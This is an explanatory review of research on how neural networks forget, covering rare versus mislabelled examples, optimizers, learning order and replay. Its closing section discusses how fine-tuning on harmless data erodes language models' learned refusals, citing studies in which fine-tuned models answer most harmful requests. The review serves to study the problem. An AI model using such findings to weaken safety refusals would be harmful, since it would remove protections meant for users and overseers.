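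In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) sorted 3.2 billion documents into nested groups by topic and gave each group its own block of parameters. Training on a document updated the main model and only the blocks for that document's topic, so unrelated text did not change those blocks. The researchers then asked for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the elements that appear least often in the training data, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters answered 17 percent correctly. The same model with topic blocks, which added about 10 percent to the parameters used for any one question, answered 83 percent correctly.

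The researchers attribute the ordinary model's poor results to forgetting caused by dissimilar documents. This is plausible, but the new design also had much more room to store facts, because its complete set of blocks was far larger than the part used for any one question. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reduced interference between documents.

### How the optimizer changes the penalty for rarity

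Forgetting between exposures can't explain everything, because rare examples can be slow to learn even when every update includes them. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified problem in which each class k has its own parameter w and its own loss, w²/2. Training minimizes the average of these losses, weighted by the frequency π of each class. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, the distance left to cover after t steps is

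wₖ(t) = (1 − ηπₖ)ᵗ wₖ(0)

Suppose one class makes up a tenth of the data and another a thousandth. A learning rate of 10 brings the common class to its target in one step, while the rare class takes 69 steps to get halfway. Raising the learning rate much further would make the common class overshoot its target by more at each step. Sign descent, the stand-in for Adam, avoids this problem by moving every parameter by the same amount, η, at each step.

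Kunstner and colleagues produced the same effect with images. They started with the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, which has ten classes of about 5,000 images each. They then added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and adding a small barcode in one corner. The common and rare classes each made up about half of the data. On the original dataset, gradient descent and Adam both brought the loss to zero. On the extended dataset, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam improved on both halves.

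In this experiment, the researchers used the whole dataset, including the rare images, for every update. The model learned the rare classes slowly because each contributed only a small share of the gradient. Adam largely removes this disadvantage, but it doesn't stop a model from forgetting a fact between appearances. Chang and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and still saw the model's memory of the invented facts decay.

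Unequal frequencies don't always slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues point out that if the inputs are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast. An update on one example then hardly affects predictions for the others, so a common class gains nothing from having many examples. Gradient descent fits common classes faster when their examples are similar enough for one update to improve many predictions. The researchers also found that gradient descent did better when they gave rare classes more weight in the loss, although this changes the training objective.

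*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* also explains why Muon does better than Adam on rare material. Some of a language model's weight matrices work roughly like a lookup table that links a pattern for each fact's subject to a pattern for its answer. An update to such a matrix is a sum of changes in different directions, and common facts usually dominate the largest changes. Muon rescales the update to give all these directions the same strength, which gives rare facts a larger share. Adam rescales each number in the update separately, so it can leave the directions uneven.

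The researchers tested this explanation by using Muon for some parts of a model with 160 million parameters and Adam for the rest. After 10,000 steps, the loss on new text was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the matrices thought to store associations lowered the loss to 3.59, about 94 percent of the full improvement. Using it only for the matrices that determine which earlier words the model attends to gave about 9 percent. These losses are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show that the improvement came from rare facts. A separate test of factual knowledge gives better evidence because some classes were more common than others. Both optimizers did well on the common classes, and Muon did better on the rare ones.

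These optimizer experiments measured how well models learned and not how long the results survived later training.

### Frequency and the loss of facts

The experiments with invented facts show that models forget, but they don't show whether models forget rare facts sooner than common ones, because every fact in the decay measurements was shown ten times. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared facts of different frequencies. Before training models on English Wikipedia, they marked every passage that referred to a given person, place or other entity, including indirect references such as "the team", so they could count how often the subject and answer of a question appeared together. They then tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right between two tests, and as forgotten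 if it changed from right to wrong.

Both learning and forgetting increased with frequency, which, taken at face value, contradicts the claim that rare facts are lost first. The model learned 8 percent of the facts in the rarest group, with 1 to 10 shared passages, and forgot 5.2 percent of those in the most common group, with more than 1,000. Frequency therefore didn't determine the outcome for each fact.

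However, these figures appear to be shares of all the facts in each group, including those the model never learned and so could not forget. If the model knew two thirds of the common facts, losing 5.2 percent of the whole group would mean forgetting about 8 percent of the facts it knew. If it knew only 5 percent of the rare facts, losing 1 percent of that group would mean forgetting a fifth of the facts it knew. Testing the claim requires the rate of loss among facts the model had already learned, preferably with similar margins.

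The experiment also differs from fine-tuning on unrelated data because Gottesman and colleagues counted only facts that appeared in the training text between the two tests. The common facts that the model forgot were therefore ones it was still being trained on. Some of these changes may have been small fluctuations in answers that the model scored only slightly above the alternatives. The model learned the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, and training ended there, so the experiment can't show whether these late-learned facts would have been forgotten first.

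How the text refers to an entity may also matter. Among facts with more than ten shared passages, those the model answered correctly were somewhat more likely to have appeared with both names spelled out. The gap was largest for the most common facts, which might explain why the model forgot some of them. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suggest replacing indirect references with full names to test whether the wording causes the difference.

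Another of their experiments fits the idea that rare facts have smaller margins. The researchers put a false statement in the prompt, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and had the model complete the same sentence. The model gave the false answer more often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. Facts were also easier to override if the model had switched between getting them right and wrong during training. But a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so this is at most indirect evidence about forgetting.

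Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, examined what happens to known facts during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to give the identification codes of biomedical terms, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". One experiment used 800 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions, and they fine-tuned the model on half of them for 20 passes through the data. Before fine-tuning, the model knew 43 of the 800 codes. For 24 of these, it gave a wrong code after at least one pass.

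The researchers estimated that known codes for terms in the fine-tuning data went wrong at about a tenth of the rate of those for terms left out of it. None of the three measures of frequency, which included how often the code appears in biomedical articles, had a statistically significant effect on the rate.

This is weak evidence that frequency doesn't matter, because it covers only the 43 terms the model already knew. The best estimate was that codes one standard deviation more frequent were lost at about a third of the rate, which fits the claim that rare facts are lost sooner. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a tenth of the rate to slightly above an equal rate, so the data fit either a strong protective effect or none. Those 43 terms were probably also among the more common ones, which would leave less variation in frequency to study. A code also counted as lost after a single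 wrong answer, even if the model later recovered it or still had the knowledge in some hidden form.

Frequency did predict learning in the same study. In a separate experiment with 800 terms for physical abnormalities and symptoms, the model learned a term's code faster when the code appeared more often in biomedical articles, and when a curated database linked the term to more diseases. How often the term itself appeared in articles made no significant difference. A sample of 800 terms can reveal effects that the 43 terms in the forgetting analysis could not, so these results don't prove that frequency matters for learning but not for forgetting. The clearest result on forgetting is that the model retained known codes longer when the fine-tuning data included them.

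## Image classifiers that forget first what they learned last

Image classifiers make it easier to compare the order of learning with the order of forgetting. Researchers can test a network on every image after each epoch (one pass through the training data), then train it on other images and record which of the earlier ones it gets wrong first. In these experiments, the images a network learned last are mostly the first it forgets, although the most striking figure for this link makes it look stronger than it is.

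### Forgetting while the data stay the same

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) studied networks that trained on a single dataset throughout. They defined a forgetting event as a change from a right answer to a wrong one on the same training image. To save computation, they checked each image only when it came up in training, so they missed some events. They called an image unforgettable if the network learned it and never got it wrong afterward.

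On MNIST's handwritten digits, 91.7 percent of the images were unforgettable in all five runs, compared with 31.3 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks tended to forget the same images from one run to the next, and the number of times each image was forgotten had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs. To see how much forgetting happens by chance, the researchers gave a copy of the network the same updates with the numbers in each one shuffled, which preserved the update's size but not its direction. The copy forgot no image more than twice.

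The unforgettable photographs tended to be easy to recognize, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones had unusual features. When the researchers removed the 30 percent of CIFAR-10 images with the fewest forgetting events and trained a new network on the rest, it classified new images about as well as before. Most of the removed images therefore probably had low memorization scores, because the network could learn much the same things from the remaining ones.

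The network tended to forget images more often if it had learned them late, but the relation was only moderate. The rank correlation between how many presentations the network needed to first get an image right and how many times it forgot that image was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The network needed no more than three or four presentations to learn many of the images it later forgot.

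In these runs a network could soon relearn what it forgot, because every image appeared again in the next epoch. Toneva and colleagues also tried withholding images for longer. They divided 10,000 CIFAR-10 images into two sets of 5,000 and trained on each set for 20 epochs in turn. With a random split, the network lost some accuracy on the set it wasn't training on. They then put images with no forgetting events (unforgettable images) in one set and images with at least one (forgettable images) in the other. While the network trained on the unforgettable images, it lost far more accuracy on the forgettable ones than it had lost with the random split. It lost very little accuracy on the unforgettable images while it trained on the forgettable ones.

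Past forgetting therefore predicted later forgetting, but the researchers suggest that the forgettable images may also "support" the unforgettable ones. A network that trains on odd photographs of planes still practices recognizing planes, whereas training on typical planes may do little to preserve the odd ones. The unforgettable images may have lasted because later training kept reinforcing them, even if the network had not learned them more firmly.

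### Training on new classes

In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) reduced this overlap by switching to classes the network had not seen. They divided CIFAR-100's classes into two halves of 50 and trained ten networks of a standard design, ResNet-18, for 100 epochs on the first half and then 100 on the second. Each network had separate outputs for the two halves, and they used the matching outputs for each test image, so the network never had to distinguish old classes from new ones.

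For each image in the first half they computed

learning speed = (1/E) Σₑ 1[right after epoch e]

where E is the number of epochs and the bracketed term is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly after epoch e and 0 if it doesn't. The score is simply the share of epochs after which the answer was right. An image that the network got right from epoch 10 onwards would score 0.91, and one that it got right from epoch 60 onwards would score 0.41. The formula also works for test images, which the network never trains on.

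This score only approximates learning time. An image that the network classified correctly after every second epoch would score 0.5, and so would one that it learned at epoch 51 and never forgot. Some low-scoring images may therefore have been unstable rather than learned late, and it would be unsurprising if a network soon forgot an image that it had already forgotten many times.

After the switch, accuracy on the first half fell sharply. The networks still classified most of the quickly learned images correctly throughout training on the second half, but they immediately began misclassifying many of the slowly learned ones. Hacohen and Tuytelaars found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and on part of TinyImageNet, another photograph dataset. It also held for networks with a half or a quarter of the width and depth, although the bigger networks retained more of the slowly learned images.

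Part of the sudden loss may have come from the learning rate. It started at 0.1 and fell during training, so the networks were taking small steps when they learned the images that took longest to learn. If the rate returned to 0.1 for the second half, the larger steps could have made the networks forget those images regardless of the new data. A run that raised the rate again but kept training on the first half would separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the new data.

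### Why 0.995 overstates the link

To measure this pattern, Hacohen and Tuytelaars counted an image as remembered if a network classified it correctly at the end of both halves. For each test image, they calculated the share of the ten networks that remembered it. They then grouped images with similar shares and averaged the learning speeds within each group. The correlation between the shares and these averages was 0.995.

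With ten networks, the share can take only eleven values, so the figure is based on at most eleven points, each an average over many images. Averaging removes the differences between individual images, which make it hard to predict what will happen to any one image.

An invented example shows how much averaging can raise a correlation. Suppose the 5,000 test images from the first half are split evenly into eleven groups by how many of the ten networks remember them. The average learning speed rises steadily from 0.4 for images that no network remembers to 0.6 for images that all ten remember, and within each group, learning speed has a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation across single images is then only 0.30, so learning speed explains about 9 percent of the variation in how many networks remember an image. But each group holds about 455 images, so averaging shrinks the scatter from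 0.2 to about 0.009, and the correlation across the group averages is about 0.99. The true correlation for single images may be much higher than 0.30, but we can't infer it from the 0.995.

The definition of "remembered" also creates part of the link between learning speed and memory. An image that a network never learned has a learning speed of zero. It also counts as not remembered, although there was nothing to forget, because the network can't classify it correctly at the end of both halves. Suppose a network never learns 30 of 100 images, learns the other 70 at a speed of 0.8, and then forgets half of those 70 at random. The 35 remembered images have an average speed of 0.8, while the other 65 have an average of 0.43 because 30 of them scored zero. Learning speed would seem to predict memory even though it had no effect on which images the network forgot.

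A fairer test would use only the images that a network classified correctly at the end of the first half. The paper's plots of individual images allow a rough version of this test. They show each image as a row, sorted by learning speed, and mark the epochs after which most of the ten networks classified it correctly. Among images classified correctly just before the switch, the slowly learned ones were more likely to be misclassified soon after it. The link is therefore real, but its strength for a single image and a single network is unclear. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) describe the result as a "connection" in the abstract of the paper's 2025 version, *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*, where the earlier abstract had "a strong correlation".

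### Keeping some of the old images

The researchers then repeated the experiment with replay. At the end of the first half, they stored a random sample of 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 of that half's 25,000 images (4, 12 or 40 percent). During the second half, the networks alternated between batches of new images and batches of stored ones.

Larger stores preserved more of what the networks had learned. Average accuracy over the two halves was 69.0 percent with the 4 percent store and 79.2 percent with the 40 percent store, although the first figure has a standard error of almost 9 points. The order of forgetting stayed the same. With a small store, the networks retained mainly the images they had learned quickly, and with a larger one they retained most of those plus some they had learned more slowly. The plots again cover test images, so the stored photographs helped the networks recognize images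 outside the store.

The absolute correlation between the size of the store and the average learning speed of the remembered images was 0.966, with larger stores leading to a slower average. Like the 0.995 figure, this one has the weakness of comparing averages. The trend also follows almost automatically once the easy images are remembered without replay, because any further images that the store saves from being forgotten must be ones learned more slowly. Hacohen and Tuytelaars used the finding to design Goldilocks, a method that leaves the fastest-learned and slowest-learned images out of the store.

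### How much depends on the later data

Hacohen and Tuytelaars partly support the view that learning speed alone, and not the content of later training, determines what a network forgets. They write that they can predict which images are at risk whatever the new task is. Their evidence is indirect. They varied the second task and looked at which stored images worked best in replay. The best choice stayed similar whether the network next learned other classes, learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, or trained on random labels.

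Even if the same images are always the most vulnerable, how much a network forgets can vary. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports an experiment with a fixed first task, four intervening tasks and a last task that varied in how many classes it shared with the first. The network forgot more when the first and last tasks shared fewer classes. Both results fit the toy model if learning speed reflects an example's margin and the later training data determine how fast that margin shrinks.

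*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) studies how much each new task makes a language model forget each earlier example. The paper finds simple patterns in these effects and uses them to predict which examples a model will forget. Its predictions are better than those of earlier methods, which compared the meaning of the new task with that of the old examples. A task that seems unrelated can therefore still cause forgetting, and a developer may not be able to tell from the subject of the new data which examples are at risk.

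### A weaker link in language models

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, directly compared the order of learning with the order of forgetting in Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 21 sets of multiple-choice questions, including science questions and grammar judgments, and reduced every question to two options. For each set, they fine-tuned the model on the right answers, then on random answers to make it forget, and then on the right answers again.

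The researchers counted a question as forgotten at the first epoch in which the model's confidence in the right answer, relative to the wrong one, was 0.6 or less, and as learned at the first epoch of the final stage in which that confidence was at least 0.6. The questions the model learned first were typically the ones it had forgotten last, but they describe this as a "consistent, modest" correlation.

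Several features of the experiment could have affected the size of this correlation. The researchers left out questions that the model never learned, which would otherwise have counted as forgotten. They also left out questions that it never forgot, which removed the most durable ones. They measured learning order as the model relearned the questions after the forgetting stage, so a question that it forgot only at the last moment may have started close to the threshold and crossed it again quickly. That would strengthen the correlation for reasons unrelated to how the model first learned the question. The random answers would weaken it, because with two options about half of the training questions kept their right answer by luck.

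Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for why the link is weak. The model could already do many of these tasks in part after pretraining, so fine-tuning mostly adjusted how it answered. The order in which it learned the questions may therefore reflect what it could already do more than how hard the questions were. The image classifiers started with no knowledge of the photographs, so their learning speed was a better measure of how hard each image was.

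The same study's evidence on margins is mixed. The model forgot more on question sets where it had been less confident in the right answers, as the toy model predicts, but within a set, its confidence on a question didn't predict whether it would forget that question. Difficulty didn't predict forgetting either. The model forgot a harder collection of science questions more fully than an easier version of the same test. The loss was also shallow, since a simple classifier could still pick out the right answers from the model's internal state. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* attributes the slower decay of internal representations to noisy drift in the parameters.

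*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a less artificial case of forgetting than the one caused by random answers. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B, an open model already fine-tuned as an assistant, on 52 million tokens of chemistry data. They then measured how much the loss rose on 50,000 examples from the assistant fine-tuning. On average, it rose most on the examples the model had predicted least well after pretraining alone.

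This fits the pattern in image classifiers if unfamiliar examples took longer to learn, which the experiment didn't measure. The steady trend, like the figure of 0.995, comes from averages over groups of examples, so both overstate how well familiarity predicts the loss on any one example.

Language models also show forgetting events like those that Toneva and colleagues counted. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) followed several Qwen2.5 models through post-training that improved their overall performance. Afterwards, a model could answer incorrectly between 6.1 and 16 percent of the questions that its base model had answered correctly. The models often alternated between right and wrong answers from one checkpoint to the next, so a study that tests a model only before and after fine-tuning may count a temporary wrong answer as a lasting loss.

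### The order of tasks

The order in which a network learns examples on its own differs from the order in which a developer teaches tasks. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, studied the second kind of order. Kwapong divided three image datasets into pairs of classes and trained small networks on one pair, A, and then another, B, or on B and then A. The paper compares two quantities:

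forgetting = loss on A after (A, then B) − loss on A after A alone

order gap = loss on A after (A, then B) − loss on A after (B, then A)

The two had rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. They differ only in the last term, and a network that has just finished learning A does about equally well on A whether or not it learned B first, so Kwapong calls the result "close to true by construction". The result doesn't show whether a network loses its late-learned examples first.

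Another part of the paper is more useful here, because it compares tasks that the network had learned well with one type that it had only half learned. When later training moves the parameters by a small amount δ, the loss on A changes by approximately

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of A's loss when training on A ends, and H describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. If the network has learned A well, g is close to zero and only the second term matters. That term grows with the square of the movement, so very small movements do almost no harm. If the network has only half learned A, the first term matters too, and it grows in direct proportion to the movement.

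In the networks that reached 97 to 99 percent accuracy, the gradient left over from A was 2 to 7 percent as large as B's. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch reached 78 percent, and with separate outputs for each task, its leftover gradient was 94 percent as large as B's. It lost an average of 4.1 percentage points of accuracy on A. A network that started from features learned on a much larger photograph collection lost 0.7 points on the same pairs of classes. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't show how much of the first network's extra loss came from having learned A less well.

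This may be one reason slowly learned images go wrong soon after a switch. If training ends before the network has fully fitted them, even small updates can affect them. But the first term can also be negative, so training on B may improve a half-learned task.

Teaching something early does not protect it either. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) varied the order in which people and networks learned a rule and its exceptions. Networks that learned the exceptions first were 12.9 percentage points less accurate on the exceptions than networks without a set order, and 2.0 points more accurate on cases that followed the rule. Networks that went from simple to complex did slightly better than those without a set order. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, by contrast, every image in the first half was available from the first epoch, and the networks learned some sooner because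 they were easier. The networks retained those images better, but probably not because they learned them early.

### Learning speed is not frequency

These studies support the second part of the claim, that networks tend to lose sooner what they learned later, but they don't test whether rare things are lost sooner. In CIFAR-100 every class has the same number of images, and each training image comes up once per epoch. By the end of the first half, the networks had trained on the slowest image as many times as on the fastest, so the slow images weren't slow because the networks saw them less often.

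The closest thing to a comparison of frequencies is a comparison of two datasets. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and Toneva and colleagues found that only 7.6 percent of its training images were unforgettable, compared with 31.3 percent for CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes, and some of its photographs appear several times under different labels. The 36 most forgotten images were all of this kind, so the network forgot them at least partly because their labels conflicted.

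Some slowly learned images may still be rare in the relevant sense, because a class of 500 photographs might include only two or three of some unusual type, leaving the network few similar images to learn from. Neither study counted such types. Maini, Garg and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* that neither the epoch at which a network first gets an image right nor the number of times its answer flips shows why the image is hard. A network may learn a photograph slowly because few others resemble it, but also because the photograph is ambiguous or mislabeled.

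## Rare examples compared with mislabelled ones

To tell such causes apart, Maini and colleagues measured both how late a network learns each example and how soon it forgets it. They also varied how many images of each type the training data contained. Their networks learned rare images late but forgot them hardly any sooner than common ones, whereas they forgot mislabelled images quickly.

### Second-split forgetting

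The researchers divide a dataset at random into two halves, A and B. They train a network on A until it fits every example, then continue training on B alone with the same settings. After each epoch they check which examples in A the network still gets right. They call this second-split forgetting, and they define two times for each example in A:

learning time = the first epoch of training on A from which the network always gives the example's label

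forgetting time = the first epoch of training on B from which the network never gives that label again

Suppose during training on B the network gets an image right for three epochs, wrong in the fourth, right in the fifth and wrong from the sixth onward. The image's forgetting time is 6, because the error in the fourth epoch was temporary. An image that the network still gets right after the last epoch has no forgetting time. For a mislabelled image, these definitions use the wrong label from the training data, so a network that forgets the image may have begun to classify it correctly.

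Training on A normally continues until the network fits all of it, so every image counted as forgotten was once learned. In the experiment by Hacohen and Tuytelaars, an image that the network never learned could also count as forgotten.

### Mislabelled, complex and rare images

Maini and colleagues first gave a random wrong label to 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 images in each half. The network learned many of these images at the same time as correctly labelled ones. During training on B it soon stopped giving the wrong labels, but it never forgot a large share of the correctly labelled images. If we pick one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image at random, the mislabelled one is forgotten earlier in about 94 percent of cases, but learned later in only 74 percent. The network's average confidence in an image's label during training on A identified mislabelled images about as well as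 forgetting time did, at 95 percent.

The same thing happened with text. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. By the third epoch of training on the second half of the data, it had forgotten the label for "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which the dataset labels as negative. The paper lists ten of the sentences that BERT forgot early, and all ten are mislabelled.

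Complex examples are those that take a more flexible model or more data to learn. To study them, the researchers mixed handwritten digits with photographs, so that each label covered one digit and one class of photograph. They again made 10 percent of the labels wrong. The network learned many of the photographs as late as the mislabelled images, but it retained the correctly labelled photographs far better, so late learning alone did not make an image easy to forget.

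The researchers' first attempt to study rarity failed. They used photographs from the PASCAL dataset, which shows many buses from the front but few from the side or rear. A view's rarity did not correlate strongly with how late the network learned it. The researchers suspect that some rare views were easy for other reasons, which would hide the effect of rarity.

They therefore built a dataset in which they controlled how common each class was. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 larger groups of five. The tree group, for example, contains maples, oaks, palms, pines and willows. The network had to name only the group. Within each group, they kept 500 images of one class, 250 of another, and 125, 64 and 32 of the rest, then split all the images into halves. Because some classes are harder than others, they repeated the experiment 20 times, randomly choosing which classes were common and which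 images to keep, and averaged the results.

Learning time correlated strongly with the size of an image's class, but forgetting time correlated very little with it. This is direct evidence that networks learn rare things late, and against the claim that they therefore forget them early.

The design may make rare images look more durable than they would be elsewhere. Both halves contained the rare classes, so training on B reinforced the smallest classes with about 16 images each. But B also had about 250 images of each of the largest classes, and this much greater reinforcement did not make common images last noticeably longer. The labels may also have helped, because a network that no longer recognized willows could still classify one as a tree from its resemblance to the maples and oaks that share that label. Finally, if the network forgets only a small fraction of the images during B,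 as the researchers say can happen, a difference between rare and common ones would be hard to detect.

### What the later data push against

Maini and colleagues also proved two theorems about why rare and mislabelled examples differ in a linear model. Such a model multiplies each feature of the input by a parameter and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines which of two labels the model predicts.

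Each group of examples has k features of its own, whose average value is μ, and all features also contain random noise with variance σ². Set A consists mostly of two common groups with opposite labels, but also contains one rare example from a third group and one mislabelled example from the first common group. Set B contains only the two common groups, with correct labels.

The margin of an example is the model's total multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the model predicts the training label. After training on A for a large number of epochs T, the rare and the mislabelled example both have a margin of about log T, because both are among the examples closest to the decision boundary and training gives all such examples about the same margin. Any difference in how soon the model loses them must therefore come from interference.

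Training on B adds a multiple of each of B's examples to the parameters. After some time the margins are roughly

mislabelled example: log T − kμ²B₁ + noise

rare example: log T + noise

where B₁ adds up the multiples for the mislabelled example's own group. Every member of that group has the same features as the mislabelled example and the opposite label, so each update on one of them lowers its margin. The rare example has no features in common with either group in B. Only accidental overlaps in the noise can move its margin, and these are as likely to raise it as to lower it.

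For example, suppose both margins start at 6, B contains 50 examples of each common group, there are a million input features, kμ² = 5,000 and σ² = 1. Suppose also that the model learns equally from all of B's examples. By the time the updates have lowered the mislabelled example's margin from 6 to −6, the noise has typically moved the rare example's margin by only about 0.5. The updates would have to grow about 11 times larger before the typical movement reached 6. Once the model fits B well, the total size of the updates grows only with the logarithm of training time, so this would take far more than 11 times as long.

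A theorem states in general form that, at some point during training on B, the model has very probably switched its prediction for the mislabelled example to the true label while still getting the rare example right. If the group's own features make up a fixed share of the input, the chance of an exception shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows.

The other theorem covers unlimited training on B. In that case, the starting parameters no longer matter, by Soudry and colleagues' result on separable data. The model gives the mislabelled example its true label and classifies the rare example at chance, so it still gets about half of such rare examples right. It keeps classifying complex examples correctly, but the proof assumes that B contains many examples from the same complex groups, so the theorem doesn't show that the model would still classify them correctly without further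 training on those groups.

In this model, a mislabelled example is fragile because B contains many similar examples with a different label, not because its own label is wrong. Maini and colleagues checked this in a simulation by mislabelling examples from rare groups instead of common ones. The network forgot them about as slowly as it forgot correctly labelled rare examples, because B contained almost no similar examples with the correct label.

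A network can also forget correctly labelled examples early. When the researchers trained a network to distinguish horses from airplanes, the images it forgot earliest included planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The network seems to have relied on the background, and most images with green backgrounds showed horses. For a network that relies on this shortcut, a plane on a green background is much like a horse mislabelled as a plane.

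### Learning rate and later evidence

The separation between rare and mislabelled examples depends on the learning rate during training on B. If the rate is very low, a large network can fit B while forgetting almost nothing from A, so all kinds of example look equally durable. A very high rate may make training unstable and erase everything the network had learned. At rates close to those used for A, forgetting times were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.8 between runs that differed only in their random choices and about 0.6 between network designs.

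Language models show a similar dependence. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, small models learned English and then Spanish, always reaching the same loss. They forgot less English when they learned Spanish with a lower learning rate, although they needed more steps.

A lower learning rate may also protect some behaviors more than others. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* found, in experiments with artificial grammars, that the time until a model stopped using a missing rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until its internal representation of the rule decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the rate. Halving the rate would therefore double the time until the model stopped using the rule and quadruple the time until the representation decayed. Training pushed steadily against using the rule, while the rule's representation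 drifted randomly. This loosely resembles the contrast between the mislabelled and the rare example, but the drift came from the optimizer's updates, not from overlaps between inputs.

There appears to be no direct replication of the CIFAR-100 test. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), a comparison of many difficulty measures, leaves out second-split forgetting because that measure requires fine-tuning on an additional dataset. *T-MARS* (2023) adapts the method to pictures and captions from the web, and warns that the choice of second dataset directly influences which examples the model forgets.

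*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) casts some doubt on treating durability as a fixed property of an example. Daga and Ramu fine-tuned image classifiers on retinal scans and photographs of birds and estimated how fast each classifier forgot each image. The correlation in these rates was 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same design, but only 0.30 between two different designs on the retinal scans. Fewer than 1 percent of images were steadily forgotten without being relearned. However, the classifiers kept training on the same images throughout, so these figures describe fluctuations more than forgetting caused by new data.

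### How late-learned examples can still go first

Hacohen and Tuytelaars found that networks mostly lose first what they learned last. This pattern could hold even if networks don't lose rare examples early, because rarity is only one cause of late learning.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, a network learns 900 early and 100 late. Half of the late ones are mislabelled and half are rare. Later training makes the network forget 45 of the early images, 45 of the mislabelled ones and 3 of the rare ones. Late learning and forgetting are then strongly linked, because the network has forgotten 48 percent of the late-learned images and 5 percent of the early ones. But the mislabelled images account for nearly all of that difference, since the network has forgotten only 6 percent of the rare ones.

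Two other results from Maini and colleagues fit this explanation. They removed images from CIFAR-10 and retrained the network. Compared with removing random images, removing those learned last reduced accuracy on new images more, and removing those forgotten first reduced it less. The late-learned images therefore included many useful ones that the network did not forget early. With the Adam optimizer, the network learned many mislabelled and correctly labelled images together but still forgot the mislabelled ones sooner, which learning order can't explain.

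The two studies also used different kinds of second dataset. Maini and colleagues trained on more images of the same classes, which kept training the features that the old images needed, whereas Hacohen and Tuytelaars switched to new classes and saw a sharp loss. The linear model would not predict that loss, because learning new groups with separate features should barely affect the old ones. Real networks, however, reuse features. Rare images may have lasted in the CIFAR-100 test partly because the second half kept those shared features intact.

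Experiments on facts suggest the same. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly erased much of what it had learned about earlier ones, while fine-tuning it on part of its original data did not. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on facts about invented people. Its recall of real facts collapsed before it could recall almost any of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and later declined again. Facts about different people need not contradict each other, so the early collapse can't come from the direct opposition that a mislabelled example faces.

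### Which kind of example is a refusal?

Maini and colleagues' experiments did not involve refusals, so applying their results to safety training is an inference. Suppose a model has learned to refuse in some unusual context, and someone then fine-tunes it on harmless requests with helpful answers. This training should barely affect the refusal if the refusal resembles a rare example, but should push the model toward answering if the refusal resembles a mislabelled one.

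A refusal is in effect correctly labelled, but it is still an exception, because language models answer most requests. A question about how to make toxic gas from cleaning products has the form of an ordinary household question, and perhaps much of its vocabulary. Fine-tuning on hundreds of answered household questions might therefore affect the refusal in the same way that training on images of ordinary horses affects an image of a plane on grass.

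Measurements inside a model support this reading. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. At successive layers, they estimated how strongly the model favored words that begin a refusal over words that begin an answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing harmful requests still grew through the later layers, but the signal for answering grew earlier and ended higher. The tendency to refuse was still present, but the general pattern of answering now outweighed it.

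Similarity between the refusals and the later data also matters, as it should if refusals are exceptions. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2 models safety training on the examples most or least similar to a later task. After fine-tuning on that task, the models trained on the most similar examples answered more of the harmful test requests, by up to 10.33 percentage points (80.33 versus 70.00 percent). That largest gap overstates the effect, because the models with the same amount of safety data had already averaged 16.67 and 10.33 percent before the task, so most of the gap was probably there from the start. Even the model trained on the least similar examples answered most harmful requests after fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unrelated data don't affect refusals.

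A rare refusal might count as a rare example because the later data may have little in common with it. If a restaurant fine-tunes a model on table bookings, nothing in the booking data resembles a request for a nerve agent hidden in a spreadsheet macro. Harmless data also never show the model answering a dangerous request. If the model represents danger with separate features, the refusal is like an example from a group that is missing from B. It may then be as durable as the mislabelled examples from rare groups in the simulation, even if it is an exception.

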